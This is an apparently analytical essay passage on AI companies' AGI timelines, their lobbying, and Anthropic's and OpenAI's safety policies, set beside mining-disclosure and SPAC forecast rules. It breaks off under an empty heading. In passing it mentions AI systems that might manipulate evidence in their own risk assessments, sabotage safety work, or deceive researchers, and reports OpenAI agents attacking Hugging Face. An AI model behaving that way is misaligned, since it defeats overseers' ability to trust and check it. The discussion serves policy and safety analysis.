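The White House adopted the race argument. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens with President Trump calling global technological dominance "a national security imperative". In it, officials promised faster permits for data centers and power, stronger enforcement of export controls, and less AI funding for states with burdensome rules. These promises overlap with what the companies wanted. But the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, many from businesses with similar wishes, so the overlap doesn't show whose submission mattered.

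The forecast plainly failed to persuade the Trump administration on chips. Anthropic had asked for limits on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The government restricted it in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. An administration that expected powerful AI within about a year, and shared Anthropic's view of China, would hardly have allowed that sale.

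### The fight over state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to a defense bill that autumn. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

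In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender, critics of the AI industry, write that promises of AGI helped motivate the ten-year ban, but they cite no document or lawmaker. The sequence of events gives their claim some support. OpenAI asked for relief from state bills in March, Altman urged senators on May 8 to adopt one light federal framework, and a House committee published the ban a few days later.

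But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a pause on new AI rules in 2024, before OpenAI's submission. Lawmakers who disliked regulation and companies facing hundreds of state bills could want a pause without believing in AGI.

The race claim is much better documented. In the December order, Trump declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that AI companies had to be free to innovate to win it. In the same passage, he placed the country in the "earliest days of this technological revolution", which does not fit Anthropic's expectation that powerful AI would arrive within about a year.

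David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and the official most identified with the policy, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance. He kept pressing for federal limits on state laws afterward. This is decent evidence that the White House didn't need the companies' timelines for this policy, though individual members of Congress may have found them persuasive.

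Short timelines were also an argument against the ban. In a *New York Times* essay that June, Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt" because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying states' hands was dangerous. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, a ban running to 2035 covers the years in which rules would matter most. Someone who fears losing to China can accept the same date and conclude that state rules must go at once, because the forecast makes the decision more urgent without showing which danger is larger.

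### The charge that warnings help the companies

Critics in Europe accused the companies of selling optimism, while in Washington they, and Anthropic above all, faced accusations of selling fear.

When industry leaders signed a 22-word warning about extinction in 2023, critics called it "self-serving hype", as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar accusation on October 14, 2025, in reply to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules to its own benefit. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

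Capture of this kind works through fixed costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The start-up closes or sells itself, and the large company has one fewer competitor.

Amodei replied on October 21 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them made no sense, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is quite a good answer to the fixed-cost argument, because the start-up in the example would pay almost nothing.

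The companies' positions on particular rules are better evidence than either man's account of motives.

| Rule | Who would have had to comply | What the companies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, during drafting in 2022 | Makers of general-purpose AI, if the EU classed it as high-risk | OpenAI lobbied against that classification, according to documents *TIME* obtained |
| Federal licenses, 2023 | Developers of the most capable models | Altman proposed them to the Senate; in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
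| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| EU code of practice, 2025 (voluntary) | Makers of general-purpose AI | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed; Meta refused |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state laws, 2025 | States | Anthropic opposed it; OpenAI had asked for relief from state bills |
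| California's SB 53, 2025 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

For the industry as a whole, this record doesn't fit the capture theory well. If the companies had wanted strict rules to shut out newcomers, they would have supported SB 1047, which small developers could ignore, but most of them fought it. OpenAI did ask for licenses in 2023, when it was well ahead, but it moved toward lighter rules as competitors caught up, which is when a company seeking capture would have wanted licenses most.

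A narrower charge against Anthropic, that SB 53 gives it a commercial advantage, is harder to dismiss. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans, which Anthropic already did, so complying costs Anthropic very little and costs its less careful rivals more. That would be true even if Anthropic sincerely believed every warning it gave. The law isn't obviously bad, however, because the public may want those rivals to publish plans too. Sacks did not name a rule that helped Anthropic but did little for safety, which he would have needed to do to show regulatory capture.

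In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies talk about extinction to *avoid* rules, by drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, he writes, while AI companies answer it by changing the subject to the future. His main example is von der Leyen, who in September 2023 repeated the wording of the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, in his account, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

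Warnings about the future seem to have added rules in the EU without displacing others. The EU finished negotiating the AI Act in December 2023, keeping its rules on discrimination in areas such as hiring and credit while adding duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the Act only in November 2025, after two years of complaints from European industry about cost. This chronology is weak evidence that the warnings displaced other rules. Kayser-Bril and Sacks also disagree about the purpose of the warnings, and both can be right only if the companies want heavy rules in Washington and light ones in Brussels.

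The open letter that Pachocki signed in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatories from leading AI companies, including Amodei (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools it would need to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Seven weeks later, von der Leyen used her annual address to call on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). Given the shared wording, her staff had probably read the letter.

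She also said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The gigafactory tender, still open at the time, offered computing power for training frontier models.

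## Company timelines in safety plans

The EU can protect its budget against a wrong forecast of when advanced AI will arrive by leaving some of the money unallocated. Safety researchers have less flexibility because they must pick problems they can solve before the systems they worry about exist. A company that publishes a forecast therefore influences which safety research people start, and its own staff are usually the first to plan around that forecast.

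### A four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI thought such AI could arrive this decade and gave the team the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

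The four-year schedule fit the forecast, because a team that finished in July 2027 would have some time left before 2030. OpenAI also made the goal unusually testable by saying that a solution would need evidence that convinced machine learning and safety researchers. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so the forecast served as a pitch to the scientists OpenAI wanted to hire.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had explained how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

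The commitment could also shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power without breaking its wording, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had then tripled every year, that amount would have been under 7 percent of the total after one year and about a quarter of 1 percent after four. Expectations had protected the AKZO project that depended on them, but they did not protect Superalignment, probably because it was competing for chips with products that were already earning money.

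Google DeepMind's researchers dealt with an uncertain date differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from April 2025. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that by 2030 powerful AI would match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They set no deadline, but because little time might be left, they wanted an "anytime" approach and concentrated on safety measures that engineers could quickly add to their existing training methods.

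This kind of plan doesn't need a probability for 2030, because its measures are useful whenever the AI arrives. The drawback is that it gives less attention to slower work, such as theory that might take a decade or methods that would require building AI differently.

### Relying on AI to do the safety research

Four years was a short time for a problem that OpenAI admitted it could not solve, and the team's plan depended on help from AI. It wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The work had three stages:

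1. Train the AI researcher with methods that still work when a task is too hard for people to judge, for example by having other AI systems help with the judging.
2. Check that the result is aligned, by searching automatically for bad behavior and examining the model's internal workings.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks catch them.

The safety plan assumed the company would reach a capability it was also promising to everyone else. OpenAI now aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team was due to finish.

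Leike had defended this approach before the team existed. He argued that people do not need to align a superintelligence themselves, only an AI good enough at alignment research, and that judging research is generally easier than producing it. The obvious objection is that people would have to trust the AI researcher before it had worked out how to make AI trustworthy. A subtle error in its work, accidental or deliberate, could spread to every system built on that work.

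The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested a small part of this. The researchers had a weak model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weak model and, with an adjusted training method, came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It did much worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers could measure these results because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for research done by an AI smarter than its judges.

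Better evidence that AI can do safety work comes from a task with clear results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated way to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. In October Anthropic reported that it had compared the two on eight questions, each against three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The automated system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 cases and beat it in the other 23, in a day or two instead of weeks or months.

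This comparison was possible because a jailbreak either works or it doesn't. Checking whether a model has good intentions is much harder, as Anthropic recognizes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI may come to do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. Developers would then have to consider the possibility that AI systems had manipulated much of the key evidence.

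Timing is another difficulty, because an automated researcher can also work on making AI more capable. Suppose that when the first such system arrives, four years of human alignment work remain, and people would need two years to build a dangerous system. If the AI does alignment research ten times as fast as people, it would finish in about five months. But if it speeds up capability research tenfold too, the dangerous system arrives after about ten weeks, with the alignment work half done. With these numbers, the alignment work finishes first only if capability research speeds up less than fivefold. A company that relies on automated safety research therefore also needs a way to limit the AI's use in capability research.

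### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used if-then commitments instead of dates. If a model reached a stated capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards and would not train or deploy the model without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" such models until safety measures kept the risk acceptable.

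A rule like this works whether the capability arrives in 2026 or 2040, but the policy still included a forecast of what rivals would do.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old version had partly worked, because it had pushed staff to build better filters against weapons questions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the capability levels had turned out to be hard to measure. Once models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer easily argue that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were released before such studies finished. No single company could provide some of the security that Anthropic would eventually need. RAND, a research institute, had judged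 that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new policy added the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI, an AI governance research center, wrote in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but had not weakened any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safety measures if they worked better and cost about the same.

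The current version, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| When AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | What it asks of the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
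| replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, holding even against well-funded teams |
| sabotage the sensitive work people rely on it for | Describe its models' abilities, behavior and monitoring in regular risk reports | A strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
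| automate or dramatically speed up research | Security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards and risk reports reviewed by an outsider | Protection against top-tier states and even the company's own chief executive, and a strong case that models have no dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. It says it cannot guarantee how safe AI will be once it is advanced enough to automate research. Its promises therefore fall furthest short of what it thinks necessary on the capability that its business plan, "closing the loop", depends on.

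Some conditional commitments remain. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But Anthropic could hardly find such evidence, because OpenAI has published a date for an automated researcher and announced in September that it had met its goal for a research intern. A rival's optimistic forecast, even one meant for investors, is enough to release Anthropic from its most demanding commitment.

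Anthropic's argument is partly right. A pause by one of several leading labs would not stop the others, and a lab that is years behind can't study the newest kinds of misbehavior in its own models. But a pause would not quickly have left Anthropic without money for research. Mowshowitz, reading the October prospectus, put its cash before the share sale at $131 billion. Its enormous computing commitments give it a stronger practical reason to keep selling models than the cost of safety research does.

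The timing of the revisions also deserves some suspicion. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to stop. It called the change minor. In February 2026 it said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. People understand a requirement better as it gets close, but they also find it more burdensome, and outsiders cannot easily tell which led to a change.

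Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company has always had that freedom, and it gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

### Public goals and their grades

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of dated goals. It describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that it will openly grade. The table shows the main goals and Anthropic's grades for them as of October 19, 2026.

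| Goal | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase of "moonshot" security projects, such as a mock research environment cut off from outside networks | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met, by a policy framework it had published |
| Training Claude in line with its constitution, the document that sets out its values | October 1, 2026 | Retired; some testing less extensive than intended |
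| Finding jailbreaks better than paid outsiders do | January 1, 2027 | Met in October 2026 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements in security | July 1, 2027 | Open, with goals for data centers added |

This is more candid than most corporate reporting. Anthropic keeps the old wording of its goals on a separate page, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had expressed only "moderate confidence" in meeting the jailbreak goal, so readers can compare that expectation with the result. Anthropic had also set the test for that goal in advance.

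The constitution goal had no such test. Anthropic dropped one part of it, a regular check of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic also admits that it tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended, and it has yet to publish its reflections on which alignment goals work best. In May it delayed the security projects to move staff to other security work it thought more useful. A binding commitment would have prevented that choice, which was probably a good one, and would also have made the constitution goal harder to retire.

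### When a forecast triggers a safety rule

Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years in one.

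METR's figure of 1.97 for July was just short of that doubling. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold at that point. On November 10 Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the safety report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is going.

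There is good reason to let a forecast trigger the rule, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in the prospectus to having missed such an acceleration before. But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions had kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models.

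The threshold also came before the plans for it were ready. In its roadmap, Anthropic had called automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of its goals by then. On November 10, the central records were not due for another seven weeks, and Anthropic had retired the constitution goal three weeks earlier. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July text as its current policy.

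### Pacing the frontier

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would continue developing it. By June, Anthropic was willing to support a pause, but only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei used the title of the employees' July open letter.

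Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He defended his earlier opposition to a pause by arguing that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

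His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law.

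In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The same day, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

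That goes further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to pace itself except let the evaluators in. Delaying products costs money, so it is better evidence of belief than an essay. But pausing general release does not by itself limit training or internal use, and using AI internally speeds up the company's AI research. When OpenAI restricted one class of models in August, its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other experiments.

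Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) models the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed. Anthropic's conditional offers imply a less bleak situation, in which a lab would rather slow if its rival does too. Suppose a lab values slowing together at 10, racing while its rival slows at 8, both racing at 4, and slowing alone at 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so slowing is better when *q* is above two thirds.

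In this version, each lab's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to race, and both will keep racing if each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will. Outside evaluators could help a great deal by letting each lab see what the other was doing. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each lab would race even if it trusted the other not to, and only a law would help. Nobody outside the companies knows which number is closer to the truth, and investors pressing for faster growth would push the labs toward the second case.

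### What a wrong date costs

Suppose a team has to choose between two safety programs. The long one has a 0.6 chance of success if advanced AI takes more than four years to arrive, and fails otherwise. The short one has a 0.25 chance either way. If *p* is the chance that advanced AI arrives within four years, the long program has a 0.6 × (1 − *p*) chance of success, so it is the better choice until *p* passes 0.58.

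A team that believes *p* is 0.7 will choose the short program. If *p* is actually 0.4, the long program would have had a 0.36 chance of success, so the mistake lowers the team's chance by 0.11. A team that believes *p* is 0.4 when it is actually 0.7 will choose the long program and have a 0.18 chance of success instead of 0.25, a loss of 0.07. An exaggeration that moves the team's estimate from 0.4 to 0.55 doesn't affect its chance of success, because it still chooses the long program.

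In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl says AI companies are jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. If he is right, safety teams that trust the companies' dates are giving up slower work that would have had time to succeed.

With the numbers above, wrongly planning for early AI loses more than wrongly planning for late AI. This contradicts the usual argument for planning early, which is that a team that prepares early only wastes some effort if AI comes late, while an unprepared team may get no second chance. But the example gives the short program a low chance of success. If that chance were 0.35, wrongly planning for early AI would lose 0.01 and wrongly planning for late AI would lose 0.17. A team may also be able to repeat the short program if AI has not arrived, or divide its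 staff between the two programs.

| Plan | Chance of success if *p* is 0.4 | Chance of success if *p* is 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long program | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Short program | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Short program, then another if AI is late | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Half the staff on each program | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The third row assumes that each short program takes about two years and that the second has its own 0.25 chance. The fourth assumes that half the staff gives a program 70 percent of its full chance, since the first people hired usually matter most. Both plans avoid most of the damage from an exaggerated date. DeepMind's "anytime" approach hedges in the same way, and it depends very little on whether 2030 is right.

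The insurance argument holds when preparing early leaves later choices open, but fails when it makes early arrival more likely. Suppose the true chance of early arrival is 0.4, and a company that expects AI soon decides that it must automate research and stay at the frontier to be safe. If that raises the chance to 0.6, the long program's chance of success falls from 0.36 to 0.24, and the short program becomes the better choice. The company's plan would then look correct, although the long program was better until the company acted on its forecast.

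If one safety team switches to short research programs, little is lost as long as others keep working on long ones. But if every team relies on the same few companies' dates and switches at once, nobody is left doing the work that would be useful if those dates are too early. Public funders and universities are in the best position to prevent this because they don't have to meet a company's deadline.

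It also matters whether a company provides the resources for the safety work its forecast calls for. OpenAI used a forecast of superintelligence this decade to recruit scientists to its Superalignment team and then, by the accounts given to Fortune, withheld the computing power that the forecast was supposed to justify. A company that acts on a short timeline when it raises money, but not when it allocates its chips, is treating the forecast mainly as a pitch. OpenAI may well have believed the forecast, but the safety plan still failed because the company did not give it the resources it needed.

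How hard alignment is may matter more than the date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but doubts that researchers are a year or two from a reliable solution. He describes the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI as "nebulous". He wants a pause as soon as possible, then an international agreement, because he thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If the short program has only a 0.1 chance of success, the long one is better until *p* passes 0.83, even for a team that expects AI soon. A slowdown that lowered *p* from 0.7 to 0.4 would double the long program's chance of success, from 0.18 to 0.36.

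## Rules on estimates in mining and blank-check companies, and experiments on disclosure

Safety teams that plan around a company's forecast dates would be misled less by exaggeration if the company had to report its measurements separately from its hopes. Regulators have tried to enforce that separation in other industries. Mining companies sell shares based on metal still in the ground, and start-ups that merged with blank-check companies raised money based on revenue they had not yet earned. Regulators acted in both cases after investors had lost a lot of money.

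### The gold at Busang

In the mid-1990s Bre-X, a small company from Calgary, reported an enormous gold deposit at Busang, in the Indonesian part of Borneo. By early 1997 its estimate had reached about 71 million ounces, and its market value had peaked at around C$6 billion. Then Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company about to become a partner, drilled next to Bre-X's holes and found almost no gold. In May an independent consultant confirmed that somebody had added gold to the samples before they reached the laboratory, and the shares became worthless.

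Labels for different degrees of certainty existed before the Bre-X fraud. Parker and Dohm (2014) find measured, indicated and inferred resources in an Australian code of 1989 and in older American definitions, which allowed an inferred resource without any samples. The labels could not have exposed the fraud, because an estimate calculated correctly from doctored samples can carry any of them. 911Metallurgist's *National Instruments NI 43-101 Technical Reports* recounts that Canadian regulators began to require reports by "qualified persons" after the fraud. Their 2001 rule, National Instrument 43-101, combines the labels with a named professional who is responsible for them.

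### From exploration target to proven reserve

Canadian securities law adopts definitions for mineral estimates written by an industry body, the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum (CIM). CIM (2014) defines five categories. The legal text, the Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023), also permits one looser kind of figure, the exploration target.

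| Label | Evidence it needs | What the company may do with the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exploration target** | A stated basis, but too little exploration to define a resource | Publish it in writing as a range, beside an equally prominent warning that it is conceptual |
| **Inferred resource** | Limited geological evidence and sampling, enough to imply that the ore continues between sampled points but not to verify it | Report it on its own line, and use it in a preliminary economic study with a warning |
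| **Indicated resource** | Exploration and testing reliable enough to assume that the ore continues | Plan a mine and study whether it would pay |
| **Measured resource** | Detailed testing that confirms the ore continues, with tonnage and grade known to within close limits | Plan the mine in detail and make a final economic evaluation |
| **Probable reserve** | An indicated (sometimes measured) resource, plus at least a pre-feasibility study showing that mining it is justified | Report it as ore that the company could mine economically |
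| **Proven reserve** | A measured resource, the same kind of study, and high confidence in costs, permits and other practical factors | The same, with the highest degree of confidence |

Moving a mineral resource from inferred to measured takes more drilling and sampling, while turning it into a reserve takes an argument about costs, prices, permits and buyers. Geologists can know a deposit almost perfectly and still have no reserve if the metal price is too low or a government will not allow the mine. Lucivero and colleagues similarly separate expectations about whether a technology will work from expectations about whether anyone will use it.

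The rule also bars companies from adding inferred resources to the other categories. A company with 1 million ounces of indicated gold and 2 million inferred may not announce 3 million. CIM expects only that the majority of inferred resources could be upgraded to indicated with more exploration. If 55 percent were, the company would have about 2.1 million indicated ounces.

Companies also may not publish the gross value of the metal in the ground. At the gold price of early 1997, roughly $350 an ounce, Bre-X's claimed 71 million ounces came to about $25 billion, but that figure leaves out the cost of mining it. Estimates of what AI will be worth to the economy often leave out costs in the same way.

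An exploration target is the closest thing in mining to a vision. Canada lets companies disclose one if they state "with equal prominence" that nobody knows whether more exploration will turn the target into a resource. A hedge in a footnote would break the rule. The rule binds only the company, so a newspaper could still drop the warning, as some did with Altman's.

### The person who signs

A qualified person is an engineer or geoscientist with a relevant degree, at least five years' experience in the field, and good standing in a professional association that can suspend or expel its members. CIM adds that they should be satisfied they "could face their peers" and show competence in the type of deposit concerned, so someone who knows vein gold may not be qualified to judge gold in river gravel.

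A mining company must file a technical report when it first reports a mineral resource or publishes one in a prospectus.

1. At least one of the qualified persons responsible inspects the site. Companies with very early projects can postpone the visit if the weather makes it impossible, but they have to disclose this.
2. The company states whether a qualified person has verified the sampling and test data, how, and, if not, why not. It names the laboratory and any connection between the two.
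3. Each qualified person signs a certificate giving the date of the last visit, any earlier involvement with the property, and whether they are independent of the company. They also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the report leaves out nothing that would make it misleading.
4. The company files the report publicly. It may not include a disclaimer by which the signer avoids responsibility for their own part, and the company must keep the laboratory certificates and drilling records for seven years.

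Independence is required when a company first joins the market, when it first publishes a resource estimate, and when its total resources or reserves change by 100 percent or more. Established producers are mostly exempt, presumably because mining soon shows whether their estimates were right.

The rule's definition of disclosure includes oral statements likely to reach the public, and CIM's *Understanding NI 43-101* mentions news releases, corporate presentations and websites. A mining executive who gives a new gold estimate on a podcast therefore needs a qualified person to support it. Amodei didn't need anyone's approval when he gave Patel his odds for powerful AI.

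The United States took longer to adopt a similar system. Its old guidance let mining companies report reserves but generally not resources, so investors in New York got less information than investors in Toronto. The SEC's replacement, part 1300 of Regulation S-K, took effect for financial years starting in 2021. Companies with material mines must now report resources too, using similar labels and supported by a qualified person's report. The American rule does not require that person to be independent, but the company must disclose the relationship, and the qualified person can be liable under Section 11 if the report supports a share offering.

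### Whether the estimates got better

The Canadian rules changed what companies may publish, but it is harder to show that they made estimates more accurate. The obvious test is to compare the metal a company predicted with the metal it recovered. That is possible only for deposits that become mines, and companies build mines on the deposits that look best, so the test leaves out most of the bad estimates. Reserves also depend on prices, so if the price of gold falls by a third, a reserve can shrink by half even though the geologists made no mistake.

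A fraud like the one at Busang would be harder now, though still possible. A qualified person has to visit the site and describe how the data were checked, but doesn't have to drill new holes, which is how Freeport-McMoRan discovered the fraud. Freeport had a strong motive to check because it was about to invest its own money in the mine. Requiring a professional's signature discourages carelessness, but independent replication can expose deliberate fraud.

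For years, CIM's guidance also discouraged companies from using inferred resources to show the public that a mine would be profitable. Regulators then allowed this in preliminary economic assessments, and CIM removed the guidance in 2014 to match. In the same revision, it added the sentence saying that the majority of inferred resources could be upgraded, which it explained as a recognition of their greater use in those assessments. That claim can at least be tested by counting, from company filings, how many inferred resources moved up a category after further drilling. Such a count would be a better reason for the sentence than consistency with the regulators.

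In June 2025 the regulators proposed replacing the whole instrument. Blakes' *CSA Proposes Amendments to Modernize and Streamline Canada's Mining Disclosure Standards* calls this the first significant update in 14 years, and CIM's *National Instrument 43-101* (2025) explains that the definitions had not kept pace with the industry. Mining has changed more slowly than AI, so anyone writing categories for AI claims should expect to revise them much more often.

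After 25 years of strict labels for ore, companies in the same market under the same regulators still publish other kinds of long forecasts without them. The Canadian Securities Administrators report in *Canadian securities regulators publish report on continuous disclosure reviews* (2026) that companies have been publishing multi-year forecasts for industrial projects that do not count as mineral projects. They also found more companies mentioning AI, some with false or exaggerated claims about how much they use it.

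### How blank-check companies came to publish forecasts

A blank-check company, or SPAC (special purpose acquisition company), sells shares to the public before it has a business. Its founders, called sponsors, put most of the money in escrow and usually have 18 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with. The SPAC's shareholders vote on the deal, and those who dislike it can take their money back. If the merger goes through, the private company becomes listed on the stock exchange without an ordinary share offering.

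The sponsors' pay gives them a reason to close almost any deal. They typically receive a 20 percent stake in the SPAC, which is worth something only if a merger happens. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) cites research that puts sponsors' average net gain at $51 million, and sponsors can profit even when the shares fall after the merger. They are supposed to examine the private company's forecasts on behalf of the other shareholders, but they also need those shareholders to vote for the merger.

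Companies that go public through an ordinary initial public offering tend to leave out projections, because Congress excluded those offerings from the 1995 safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Lawyers reasoned that a merger with a blank-check company is not an initial public offering, so the safe harbor applied, but the question was unsettled. In April 2021 John Coates, then a senior SEC official, warned that the exclusion might cover these mergers too. By then, start-ups had already published forecasts relying on the lawyers' reasoning.

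The forecasts could be very specific. When the electric car maker Polestar went public through a SPAC in 2021, it gave target launch years for three models it had yet to build, and two of those targets proved too optimistic. In *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, Yao (2026) used a language model to analyze transcripts of 709 conference calls about such mergers and found that about 12 percent of sentences were forward-looking. Most of these gave concrete timelines, capacity plans or targets, so they were forecasts in the sense used here, meaning that events could prove them wrong.

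### How wrong the revenue forecasts were

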